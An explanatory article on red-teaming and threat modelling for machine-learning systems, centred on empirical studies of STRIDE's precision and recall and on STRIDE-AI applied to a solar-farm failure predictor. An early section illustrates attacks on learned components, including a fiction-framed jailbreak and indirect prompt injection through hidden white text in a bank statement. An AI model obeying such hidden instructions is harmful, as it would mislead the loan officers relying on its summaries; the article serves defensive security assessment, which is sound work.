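# Red-teaming and threat modelling as ways to assess machine-learning systems: scope, evidence and limits

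## What red-teaming and threat modelling are

Red-teaming and threat modelling are two ways to find out how a computer system could fail under attack, ideally before a real attacker does. A red team, whose members may be people or programs, tries to make the running system fail in ways its owner would want to know about. In threat modelling, analysts go through the system's design part by part and write down what an attacker could do to it and how the owner should respond. Both methods began in ordinary computer security, and people now also use them to assess systems whose behaviour comes partly from machine learning.

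An imaginary bank that takes loan applications online can illustrate the differences. A screening model scores each application from 0 to 100, and the bank refuses anything under 50 without a person looking at it. A chat assistant beside the application form answers applicants' questions and summarises their uploaded documents for the loan officers. It runs on a large language model (a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text). The bank also has the usual website, log-ins, customer database and staff.

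### Where the two methods come from

The red team began as a role in military exercises. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to war games in which the US military had some of its own people play the enemy, and the colour to the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) dates the colour much earlier, to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for its opponent. Later red-teaming kept the idea that the people who planned a defence are badly placed to see its weaknesses, so somebody else should try to beat it.

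Computer security took up the practice early. According to Infosec Institute's *The history of penetration testing*, tiger teams were attacking computer networks by the late 1960s, and most systems failed quickly. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) revisits an early-1970s assessment of the Multics operating system. The assessors found significant vulnerabilities even though Multics was more secure than its contemporaries. Karger and Schell give more weight to the assessors' demonstration that malicious software, such as a hidden trap door, could subvert the protection mechanism itself.

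Red-teaming came to AI later. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red-team exercises for attacks on machine-learning systems and for cyberattacks that use AI. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, hackers and volunteers were attacking language models at a large public event.

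STRIDE, the best-known method of threat modelling, dates from 1 April 1999. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) asked Microsoft's product teams to look for six kinds of threat in the design of every product they made. STRIDE takes its name from the initials of those six threats.

| Category | What it means | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passing for another user | A fraudster applies through a stolen log-in |
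| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone edits the income figure on a stored application |
| Repudiation | Acting in a way one can later deny | A loan officer overrides a refusal and no log records who did it |
| Information disclosure | Private data reaching the wrong people | One applicant gets to see another's payslips |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Thousands of fake applications stall the screening |
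| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | An applicant's account acquires the power to approve loans |

The memo ran in an internal Microsoft journal and, as Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE*, stayed out of public view for over a decade. The method spread anyway. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes the form it had taken by then, in which a team diagrams how data flows through the product and checks each element of the diagram against the six categories.

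Kohnfelder and Garg also distinguished between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, terms that people often use interchangeably. A threat is anything that might happen, maliciously or not, and have an undesirable effect on the system. A vulnerability is the characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit it. At the bank, the threat is that a stranger reads someone's payslips, the vulnerability is the missing access check on the payslip page, and the attack is typing another customer's number into the web address.

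### What goes in and what comes out

Threat modelling examines a system's design to identify threats. Kohnfelder and Garg place it in the design phase, before the search for vulnerabilities in the finished code. The bank can therefore do it before anyone has written the software, when a risky feature is still easy to drop. The result is a list of possible attacks, usually with a remedy for each. Some entries will be wrong, because the analysts overlooked a safeguard or imagined an attack that would not work. The bank also cannot learn from a diagram how its assistant will actually respond to a cleverly worded request.

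Red-teamers attack a working system and record the failures they can demonstrate, such as a message sent on a particular date that got the assistant to reveal a payslip. These failures are hard to dispute, but the results leave out any the team did not demonstrate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a red team finds no risks, the risks are not necessarily low, since bugs often escape notice, particularly when the team has limited access or resources.

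The two methods also overlap, because a red team needs a threat model in the narrower sense: a statement of who attacks, with what access and resources, and to what end. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank testing its vault. The bank gives its red team lockpicks and rope if it is worried about burglars, but personnel files if it is worried about people talking their way in, since lockpicks would then only arouse suspicion. CSET counts a vault that stays locked as evidence that the security works, but this is evidence only about the kind of attack the team was equipped to try. A red team that spends a month testing the loan assistant through its chat box learns nothing about whether someone could insert false records into the data behind the screening model.

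### How benchmarks, penetration tests and audits differ

A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. The bank might put the same 500 questions to every version of its assistant and count the acceptable answers. It can then compare the counts across versions, which it can seldom do with red-team findings. But attackers can ask questions that aren't among the 500. Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team can adapt to the system it is testing and design inputs to bring out its worst behaviour. If the assistant refuses a request, a red-teamer rewords it and tries again, whereas a benchmark moves on to the next question.

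Penetration testing is harder to separate from red-teaming, and people use the terms inconsistently. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) distinguishes them by scope. In the framework, a penetration test assesses technical and configuration weaknesses, often in a single system. A red-team test imitates particular real attackers against the whole institution, including its staff and procedures, on live systems and without the defenders' knowledge. It does not produce a pass or fail result. A penetration tester at the loan bank would report that the upload page accepts malicious files. A red team might telephone a loan officer, claim to be from the IT department, log in with the password it obtains, and see how long it takes anyone to notice.

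Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing differently. They write that in computer security, red-teaming means modelling an adversary and mapping vulnerabilities from that adversary's point of view, while penetration testers do the breaking in. This comes close to calling red-teaming a form of threat modelling. The ECB's distinction is more useful here, but it isn't firm either, since the EU's rules for financial firms call the ECB's red-team tests "threat-led penetration tests".

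An audit checks whether an organisation has met set requirements. For example, an auditor might check whether a bank tested its screening model for discrimination as its policy says, kept the records, and had the right person sign. A system can pass an audit and still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody considered when writing the policy. Feffer and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier writers that people who mistake red-teaming for an audit may share less about possible vulnerabilities. This is presumably because staff who expect to be graded have little incentive to point out weaknesses.

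### Learned components and four attacks on them

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. The bank's screening model is one. Its developers collected records of 200,000 past loans, noted who had repaid, and ran a training program that adjusted thousands of numbers until the scores fitted the outcomes. Nobody wrote the resulting rule or can simply read it off the numbers. If a programmer had instead written a rule to refuse applicants whose debt repayments exceed 40 per cent of income, anyone could read it, and a mistake would be on a particular line. The chat assistant contains a far larger learned component.

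Learned components have the security problems of ordinary software and some of their own. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, trace the additional attacks to the statistical, data-based nature of these systems. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, say that many of the resulting flaws have no known fix, whereas a small code change often removes a conventional flaw. They also point out that attackers will target the weakest part of a system, whether it is learned or conventional. At the bank, the weakest part may well be the log-in page.

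Four attacks recur in the cases below.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has modified so that a trained model gets it wrong. The standard examples come from vision. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made a model classify stop signs as speed limit signs. At the bank, an applicant discovers that asking for 9,900 euros instead of 10,000, and entering "consultant" instead of "freelancer", raises the score from 44 to 57, although the applicant's finances have not changed.

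*Data poisoning* happens earlier, during training. Suppose the bank retrains its model every year on recent loans. A fraud ring takes out 300 small loans through one broker and repays them all on time. The next model rates that broker's customers as safe, and the ring comes back for large loans that it does not intend to repay.

A *jailbreak* gets a model to do something its training or filters are meant to prevent. For example, suppose an assistant has been trained to refuse help with fraud. A user asks it for a scene in a novel where one character teaches another to forge a payslip, and the assistant gives the method in the dialogue.

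*Prompt injection* hides instructions in material that the model processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a CV with invisible text telling a recruiter's language model to approve the candidate for interview. A loan applicant could similarly put white text on a white bank statement, telling the assistant to describe the applicant as low-risk. The loan officer would then read a favourable summary without seeing the hidden text. This works because the model receives the bank's instructions and the applicant's document as one run of text, with no dependable boundary between them. Vassilev and colleagues also use the term for instructions that a user types in directly, and call the hidden kind *indirect* prompt injection. From here on, "prompt injection" means only the hidden kind.

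### Counting what an assessment finds

Suppose, unrealistically, that somebody knows the loan system to have exactly 20 real weaknesses. The bank's analysts hold a threat-modelling session and report 15 threats. Twelve correspond to real weaknesses and three do not. Then

- precision, the share of reported threats that are real, is 12/15, or 80 per cent;
- recall, the share of real threats that the analysts reported, is 12/20, or 60 per cent.

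*Coverage* is the share of weaknesses that an assessment finds. Measured against all 20, it is the same as recall. People also measure it against a stated list, which can give a very different figure, so a coverage figure means little without its denominator. If an industry checklist names 10 of the 20 weaknesses and the analysts found 9 of those, they covered 90 per cent of the checklist but still only 60 per cent of all 20 weaknesses.

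A red team then attacks the finished system and demonstrates five failures, all real. Its precision is 100 per cent and its recall is 25 per cent. If three of the five were already on the analysts' list, the two exercises together identify 14 of the 20 weaknesses, or 70 per cent, which is more than either exercise alone.

Precision is much easier to measure than recall. Experts may disagree about whether a few of the 15 reported threats are real, but they have only those 15 to check. Recall depends on the total number of weaknesses, including those nobody found. If the system had 40 weaknesses instead of 20, the analysts' precision would stay at 80 per cent and their recall would fall to 30 per cent, but their report would be the same. Researchers therefore need a substitute for the missing total. They can have experts draw up a reference list, plant a flaw and see who finds it, or send in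 a second team after the first has finished, though each method has its own defects.

### One word for several activities

In October 2023 a US executive order, since rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", which covers almost any test. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises by AI companies and others and found three types of team: handpicked experts, crowds of paid workers or event visitors, and language models used to attack other language models. The choice of team affects the findings. For example, crowds working under time limits tended to focus on risks where failures were easy to produce, so risks that were harder to test could be missed entirely.

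Software tools have broadened the meaning of "red-teaming" further. CSET examined 23 tools for red-teaming and related evaluation, 18 of which could run tests on a model directly. Most of those ran predetermined prompts through a predetermined process. Over half used an AI system to judge the answers, and none explicitly provided for human scoring. A fixed set of prompts with automatic scores is a benchmark in the sense given above, even when it is called red-teaming.

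Majumdar and colleagues object that red-teaming has shrunk to finding flaws in models, when it was meant to question a whole plan from the start. They have a point, because a team that only writes hostile prompts will never ask whether the bank should refuse people without human review. Sinha and colleagues cite a review that shows a related split. None of its 69 papers on conventional red-teaming reported an attack on an AI component. All of its 99 papers on AI red-teaming did, but none reported the preparatory stages of a conventional exercise, such as scanning the target.

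The cases that follow use "red-teaming" in several of these senses. The student teams, the solar-farm predictor and the e-mail system involve only threat modelling. For commercial products, red-teaming means specialists probing a product, largely by hand, and in the public exercises it means large numbers of volunteers doing so. In tests of misuse safeguards, it means skilled attackers looking for jailbreaks against a particular defence. Published attack scores come mostly from automated runs judged by a program. In the planted-flaw case, teams search a model for a fault that someone else put there. In the medical-device case, the term covers any hostile testing that a manufacturer can offer as evidence under EU law.

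## STRIDE on a publishing system: the method and how much it misses

Microsoft's product teams used STRIDE for years before anyone published figures on how many threats people find and miss with it. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, had 57 master's students apply the method to a newspaper publisher's online system. About four in five of the threats the students reported were correct, but the students missed roughly two thirds of the threats on the researchers' list. The system has no machine-learning component, so the figures show how well people do with STRIDE on the kind of system it was meant for.

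### The four steps

In the publishing system, journalists and editors put together digital editions, advertisers place ads in them, and subscribers read them online. The students received about 50 pages of documentation, including 30 descriptions of how people use the system.

Analysts first draw a data flow diagram with four kinds of element: external parties, such as a subscriber; processes, meaning running software, such as the service that delivers the newspaper; data stores, such as the database of articles; and the data flows that connect them. They can add trust boundaries, which mark where data passes between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees, such as a subscriber's device and the publisher's servers. They also write down their assumptions about the system's security. In the first two years of the study, the students had to assume that the system had no log-ins or access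 controls, kept no logs and sent everything unencrypted.

In the second step, the analysts look up which of the six categories apply to each element.

| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External party | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Data store | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
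| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

One student team drew a diagram with one process, one data store, one external party and four data flows. The number of element-category pairs it had to examine was

6 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 23.

A second external party would have raised the count to 25. Another team's diagram had two processes, two stores, five external parties and 17 flows. That comes to 79 pairs, 51 of them from the flows.

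The third step is to find concrete threats for each pair using threat trees. The students used a catalogue of 12 trees from a 2006 Microsoft book. Each tree starts from a general threat, such as tampering with a data flow, and branches into more specific ways of carrying it out. The analysts check whether each endpoint, or leaf, could happen in their system. If they have assumed that the links are unencrypted, they can discard every leaf about weaknesses in encryption, since an eavesdropper would have no encryption to break.

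Information disclosure has up to 16 leaves and denial of service up to 20, so a modest diagram can produce hundreds of threats. The diagrams in the main study had 14 elements on average, and a full listing would have averaged 214 threats. Analysts can shorten the work by treating similar elements as one, which Microsoft calls reduction. For example, a team records eavesdropping on unencrypted flows once, not separately for each flow. All the teams in the main study used reduction.

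In the fourth step, the analysts document the threats, for which STRIDE has no set format. The students wrote up each threat as a misuse case, an account of an attack that also notes where the system could prevent or detect it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, still gives much the same procedure, but also has analysts rate each threat's impact and likelihood and plan countermeasures.

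### What the students found and missed

The main study ran over two years with 41 students in ten teams. They had three lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish the work at home. This was more training than most practitioners at Microsoft had received, who according to Shostack had two hours at most. Each team could analyse the whole system or choose a part of it. Two of the researchers independently marked the 260 reported threats and disagreed about fewer than 4 per cent.

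On average, a team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 wrong ones, and missed 38.7. Mean precision was 0.81 and mean recall was 0.36.

One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. The mean recall somewhat overstates how well a typical team did, because two strong teams pull it up. Going by the published counts, half of the teams found a quarter or less of the threats they could have found.

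The team that missed only two threats had drawn the seven-element diagram with 23 pairs. Another team analysed the same part of the system with a ten-element diagram and found only 15 correct threats. However, Scandariato and colleagues found no correlation between a diagram's size and the number of correct threats. The team that missed only two also reported 15 wrong threats, more than any other team. The team with the highest precision reported 16 correct threats and one wrong one, but missed 44. A manager who could check only whether the reported threats were real would therefore have preferred this second list, even though it left out most of the threats.

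The work was slow, taking teams 25 person-hours on average, about half of it spent on documentation. They found 0.9 correct threats per person-hour, or 1.8 excluding documentation time. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats. Ten teams are too few to rule out a modest link, but the hours do not explain the gap between 8 threats and 53.

The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and most did not realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them (a correlation of 0.81). Scandariato and colleagues suggest that awareness of the difficulty leads to better results, but searching more thoroughly could equally have made the work seem harder.

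Denial of service had the most misses, almost three times as many as correct findings. The researchers looked for specific threats that every team had missed in this category and in information disclosure, and found none. They had the impression that the number of leaves had overwhelmed the teams. In repudiation, by contrast, about as many of the reported threats were wrong as were correct. Many were too vague to assess, or ignored the assumption that the system kept no logs.

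In the third year, 16 students in four teams added log-ins and access controls to the system before analysing it. Their diagrams were much larger, averaging 47 elements, and they spent about three times as long. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31. This is weak statistical evidence because it comes from only four teams, marked by a single expert, but it gives no sign that low recall was limited to a system without defences.

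This third year also gave some evidence that an incomplete analysis can still be useful. Before using STRIDE, the teams had to write security requirements for log-ins and access. All four neglected log-ins, assuming that the system would know who its users were. After using STRIDE, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, expiring sessions, monitoring of suspicious log-in attempts, and a way for subscribers to tell the real site from a fake. No comparison group spent the same time without STRIDE, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the system for longer.

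### What counted as a miss

The researchers measured recall against the catalogue because the total number of real threats is unknown. They decided which leaves applied under the stated assumptions, and counted a leaf as missed if the team had given no example of it. The correct and missed threats add up to 60 for seven of the ten teams, and to 55, 61 and 62 for the other three. A recall of 0.36 therefore means that the average team identified about a third of roughly 60 textbook threats.

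An attack that was not in the trees could never count as missed. A reported threat also counted as correct only if it clearly matched a leaf, so a team that thought of a real attack outside the catalogue would have scored lower on precision. This is a reasonable way to mark coursework on a well-studied kind of software, but it is a serious limitation for systems with learned components, because a catalogue from 2006 was unlikely to cover their particular weaknesses.

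It is unclear whether the recall figure of 0.36 overstates or understates how well the teams did. Recall against all real threats could be much lower if many of them lie outside the catalogue. But the study did not rank threats by severity, so the teams may have missed mostly trivial ones. Recall would be much lower against the full listing of 214 threats, since the average team's 21 are about a tenth of that total. Scandariato and colleagues rejected that denominator because the teams had deliberately avoided repeating the same threat for every element.

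### Two more student experiments

A later experiment, which compared two ways of going through the diagram, shows how much the reference list matters. The students in Scandariato's study had worked by element, examining each one in isolation. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* repeats a warning that this can miss threats that arise only between components. Analysts can instead work by interaction, examining a sender, a receiver and the flow between them together.

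In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) had 110 students in 27 teams use the two variants to analyse a home-monitoring system. Precision was 0.60 for both. Analysis by interaction was meant to catch more threats, but its recall was 0.49, compared with 0.62 for analysis by element, a statistically significant difference. Tuma and Scandariato attribute this partly to the interaction variant's larger and more complicated mapping table.

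The recall figures of 0.62 and 0.36 aren't on the same scale. The study that reported 0.62 used a reference list written for each team's own diagram, with about 23 threats on average, while the other counted about 60 leaves. The 0.62 study also marked more strictly, accepting a threat only if the team put it in the right place and the right category and showed that it would do some harm. This may well account for much of its lower precision. The system and the students were different too, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the marking.

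Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs during a two-hour class. Precision fell again, to 0.40 by element and 0.43 by interaction. The difference between the variants was not significant, but a statistical test did not establish that they were equivalent. One pair reported 70 threats, of which 7 were correct. The marking rules explain some of the low precision, because a threat without a description counted as wrong even if it was in the right place. Mbaka and Tuma did not count missed threats, so the replication gives no figure for recall.

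### How practitioners compare

Students may be bad at this kind of analysis. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, observed seven automotive practitioners, in two teams, as they analysed a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. Three used STRIDE by element. The other four used eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first decide which data matters most and then follow it through the system. STRIDE itself has no way of ranking threats, a known gap that eSTRIDE addresses. According to *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a newer method, Microsoft's companion rating scheme fell out of favour because it was too subjective.

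The STRIDE team reported 27 threats. The researchers judged 12 correct, none wrong, and 15 too vague to assess. One of the vague entries read: "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." Tuma and colleagues excluded the vague entries and reported a precision of 1. In the student studies, entries this vague could count as wrong. If all 15 counted as wrong here, the practitioners' precision would be 12/27, or 0.44.

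The team was not obviously faster either. Its three members together found three correct threats per hour, or about one per person-hour. The publishing-system students found 0.9 per person-hour, including the time spent on documentation.

The study did not measure recall, but the two teams' lists give a rough idea of it. The eSTRIDE team found 13 correct threats, of which the STRIDE team found only 6. The eSTRIDE team also found 8 high-priority threats, of which the STRIDE team missed 4. Where it missed threats, the STRIDE team had written remarks like "Repudiation is not a problem." So experienced people can also miss many threats, including important ones. But these are only two teams, the eSTRIDE team had an extra member, and some of the researchers had invented eSTRIDE and helped to choose who was in which team.

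| Study | Who used STRIDE | Precision | Recall | What misses were counted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, years 1 and 2 | 41 students | 0.81 | 0.36 | About 60 leaves of threat trees |
| Scandariato and colleagues, year 3 | 16 students | 0.76 | 0.31 | Leaves of threat trees |
| Tuma and Scandariato | 110 students | 0.60 | 0.62 by element, 0.49 by interaction | About 23 threats per team |
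| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 students | 0.40 by element, 0.43 by interaction | Not measured | – |
| Tuma and colleagues | 3 practitioners | 1.00, or 0.44 if vague entries count as wrong | Not measured | – |

A journal version of the industrial study, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), added a second company and brought the number of participants to 15. Participants at the first company were used to this kind of analysis, while those at the second considered themselves security novices. Expertise affected the quality of the results only slightly. This makes the student figures more believable as a rough guide, but four teams in two companies are too few to be sure. None of these studies measured practitioners' recall directly.

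### Threats that analysts assume away

Analysts miss some threats because they have ruled them out by assumption before they start looking. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) collects 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of the same system, a service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Students made 91 of the models and experts made the other five.

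Most of the assumptions, 58 per cent of the students' and 74 per cent of the experts', served to exclude threats. A typical one, "Encryption keys are stored safely", rules out every attack that begins with a stolen key. If it is false, all of those attacks are possible again. Yet 70 per cent of the students' assumptions and 58 per cent of the experts' stated only the condition, not what it implied for the threats. Someone who later found the keys in an unprotected file would have to work out which threats to reconsider.

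Van Landuyt and Joosen judged only 6.5 per cent of the students' assumptions implausible, but about a quarter of the students had made at least one such assumption, as had one of the five experts. One implausible assumption was that delivery reports contain nothing useful to an attacker, although the reports show who has received or read a document.

The diagram may be part of the problem. Many of the assumptions added facts that a data flow diagram has no standard way of showing, such as existing safeguards or which machine a process runs on. Only about 9 per cent of the assumptions referred to the attacker, explicitly or implicitly. STRIDE does not require analysts to say who is attacking or what that person can do, so a team can dismiss a threat as unrealistic without first agreeing on who the attacker is. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend that analysts model attackers and trust explicitly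 and stop relying on data flow diagrams alone.

### How firms use the method

*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 13 practitioners at seven large organisations. Their teams followed the procedure much less closely than the students had. STRIDE was the most common method, but teams did not necessarily go through the mapping table, and several interviewees thought the exact method mattered little. Documentation was often missing or out of date, so teams spent part of a session working out what the system looked like. Most teams modelled a system once, often when the software was already in use and hard to change, and seldom returned to it. Whether anyone acted on the results depended largely on the team.

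Some of this looseness has a purpose. The interviewees valued threat modelling partly because it teaches developers to think about security, and they feared that strict rules would turn it into a box-ticking exercise. They also described cases where it had prevented a real attack, including one with ransomware. But most of them were advocates of threat modelling, and the study's sponsor, the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, had supplied the contacts. None of the seven organisations had tried threat modelling and given it up.

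Firms also have no good way to tell when they have finished. Sessions usually ended when nobody could think of another threat or when the team had covered every element. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) write in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* that threat analysis does not guarantee completeness, so practitioners keep rechecking the material to reassure themselves that they have missed nothing important. The experience of the publishing-system teams suggests that neither the hours spent nor the team's confidence shows whether an analysis is complete.

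One of the Dutch interviewees called the belief that threat modelling improves security "an article of faith". An interviewee also suggested comparing the threat model with the results of a later penetration test as a partial check. Any weakness the testers find that the analysts did not list is a definite miss, but the comparison cannot reveal weaknesses that both groups overlooked.

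## STRIDE on a solar-farm failure predictor

The student experiments involved ordinary software, but Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani adapted STRIDE for systems with learned components in *STRIDE-AI* (2021) and extended their version in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). Both papers apply it to the same system, which predicts equipment failures at solar farms. Mauri and Damiani found a way to corrupt the training data despite the system's digital signatures, but their analysis could not show which sensor readings the trained model would misjudge.

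### From sensor to dashboard

LIGHT, a large European renewable-energy provider, collects readings from solar plants, and TOREADOR, the platform of an EU research project, trains and runs the model. Sensors at a plant send measurements such as voltage, current and frequency to a data logger, a network card that can sign what it sends. The logger forwards the readings to LIGHT's own network, where a program removes details that identify the plant, except in training data, which carry dummy details. The readings then stream to TOREADOR, which stores them and feeds them to the model. Once the model is in service, its predictions go back to LIGHT, where employees see them on a dashboard and can have a part serviced before it breaks.

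Mauri and Damiani start from assets, the things of value that the system uses or produces at each stage of the model's life, from requirements to maintenance. Classic STRIDE would start from a diagram of the system's processes, stores and flows. A diagram of only the running system would leave out the training set, which an attacker can alter long before deployment. For LIGHT, the 2021 paper lists nine assets: three kinds of raw data, the training data stream, the combined training and validation data, the live input, the model's parameters, and the predictions in two forms.

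### From failures to threats

Mauri and Damiani use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to identify each asset's failure modes, the ways in which it can fail. FMEA is an engineering method that began in the military and spread to aerospace and other industries. The people responsible for an asset first list what it is supposed to do. Other staff then note what each function depends on and which defects could impair it, using questions such as "What has gone wrong with this asset in the past?" Finally, security analysts match the failures to threats.

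Labelled data, the examples with known answers from which a model learns, fail if enough records are missing, false or mislabelled. Validation data, which developers use to decide when to stop training, are easier to corrupt, because changing a single record may end training too early. FMEA also covers failures that need no attacker. For example, if nearly all of LIGHT's readings came from new equipment, the model would learn little about how old equipment fails.

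Mauri and Damiani connect these failures to STRIDE through six security properties, which they redefine for machine learning. Each of the six STRIDE threats violates one of these properties.

| Property | Threat that violates it | Meaning for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Spoofing | An output verifiably came from the model |
| Integrity | Tampering | Unauthorised outsiders cannot change or add to the information that the model uses or produces |
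| Non-repudiation | Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output |
| Confidentiality | Information disclosure | Using the model reveals nothing beyond its input and output |
| Availability | Denial of service | The outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise |
| Authorisation | Elevation of privilege | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs |

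The meaning of availability changes the most. In the ordinary sense, a server is available if it responds promptly, but here its predictions must also be useful. An attacker who ruins the training data can therefore cause a denial of service without slowing the server.

Confidentiality can be defined more exactly for training data. Let *F* be the model trained on a training set *f*, and let *F′* be a model trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, which is *f* with one entry *e* replaced by a random entry *r*. The training set is confidential if, for every entry *e*, observing *F* in operation reveals no more about *e* than observing *F′* does. A model that gives each new case the label of the most similar training example fails this test badly, because the training set is part of the model and anyone who receives the model also receives the data.

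Assigning properties to assets takes more judgement than the tables show, and another expert could choose different properties and end up with different threats. In the general table, raw data need authenticity, confidentiality, availability and authorisation, but in the LIGHT example Mauri and Damiani give the raw data stream only authenticity and integrity. Across the nine assets, they mark 26 of the 54 possible pairs of asset and threat. Tampering applies to every asset and information disclosure to none, despite the careful definition of confidentiality. Leaked plant data may matter little to LIGHT, but they give no reason for leaving out information disclosure.

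### The training data stream

For the training data stream, the table lists authenticity and integrity, which are threatened by spoofing and tampering respectively. In spoofing, an attacker poses as TOREADOR's model to LIGHT, or as LIGHT to TOREADOR, which could happen to any system split between two sites. Tampering is more specific to machine learning, and Mauri and Damiani draw a threat tree for it with two main branches, inserting records that never came from LIGHT and flipping the labels on genuine ones.

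Each data logger signs its readings with a code that others cannot forge and that no longer matches if anyone alters the readings. A record from elsewhere would lack a valid signature, so the expert can delete the branch for inserted records. The label-flipping branch stays because LIGHT's platform adds the labels after the readings are signed, before it streams the data to TOREADOR.

Suppose a logger signs a series of unstable voltage readings from a device that breaks down two days later. LIGHT's platform labels the series "failure", and an attacker with access to the platform changes the label to "no failure". The signature still matches because it covers only the readings. The model then has an example in which unstable voltage appears harmless, and with enough such examples it will fail to predict breakdowns.

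This is the most useful result of the exercise, because someone who knew only that the loggers sign their data might have thought the training set was safe. LIGHT could help by signing each record again once it has a label, although an attacker who controlled the signing platform could still sign false labels. As a more general safeguard, Mauri and Damiani suggest distributed ledgers, which are shared records that no single party can quietly alter.

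Even deleting the branch assumes that nobody has interfered with the sensor itself. A signature proves which logger sent a reading but not that the reading is true, so a logger could sign false readings from a tampered sensor.

The 2022 paper also describes a tampering threat to the trained model. Someone with remote access to TOREADOR could move the model from a GPU to a CPU, which would double its response time, and its predictions would be out of date by the time they arrived.

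### Scoring the threats

Mauri and Damiani rank the threats with DREAD, Microsoft's companion rating scheme for STRIDE. An analyst scores each threat from 1 to 10 for damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and takes the average. The tampering threat to the training data scores

(7 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 5) / 5 = 4.4.

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
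|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, training data | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering, training data | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tampering, trained model | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

All three count as medium risks, but a small change in scoring could change their order. If a second analyst gave tampering with the training data a 5 for damage instead of a 7, it would tie with spoofing. The average also gives equal weight to how easily a threat can be discovered and how much damage it would do.

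Mauri and Damiani warn that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective, and they use it only for a quick preliminary ranking. As evidence they cite *On inter-Rater reliability of information security experts* (Shoufan and Damiani, 2017), in which 20 security experts assessed 45 scenarios involving data links between drones and the ground. The experts rated confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the study concerns security judgements in general and did not test DREAD. There is only one set of scores for LIGHT, so it is unknown how far other analysts would agree with them.

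### The place of an attack and the input that works

LIGHT would presumably also want to know whether some combination of readings makes the model predict no failure when a part is about to break. The analysis cannot answer this, because the answer depends on what the model has learned, not on where its data come from. The general table lists evasion, in which an attacker submits inputs that the model gets wrong, among the known attacks on deployed models. But it assigns deployed models all six properties, and therefore all six threats, so it does not help the analyst decide where to look. An authorised user could submit a misleading input and receive the model's genuine but wrong output without clearly violating any of the six properties.

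Mauri and Damiani concede that analysts cannot feasibly list every failure of a machine-learning system at the first attempt, given all possible inputs and outputs, and want them to keep updating the list. They report no attack on the LIGHT system and no comparison with a reference list, so their example provides no recall figure to compare with the students' 0.36.

Longer lists of known attacks help to some extent. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) advises reviewers to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and whoever supplies them. Reviewers at LIGHT would then have to ask how anyone would notice false readings from a logger with a valid signature. They would also ask how the team would find out about wrong outputs that cause no error reports.

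Marshall and colleagues describe 11 threats and give each a severity rating and its nearest parallels in conventional security. The first is adversarial perturbation, which means altering inputs to create adversarial examples. An analyst working from this list is unlikely to forget perturbation, but still has to find out which alterations would fool the model being assessed.

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (2020) compiled a longer list, of 78 risks in a generic machine-learning system. *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (2021), a set of slides by the institute's Gary McGraw, divides that system into nine components and assigns 13 of the risks to raw data. The institute offers its analysis as a baseline and tells analysts to examine the engineering of their own system as well. Its later analysis of large language models, which McGraw presented in a talk, lists 81 risks,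 23 of them in the "black box" foundation model, the large ready-made model on which other developers build.

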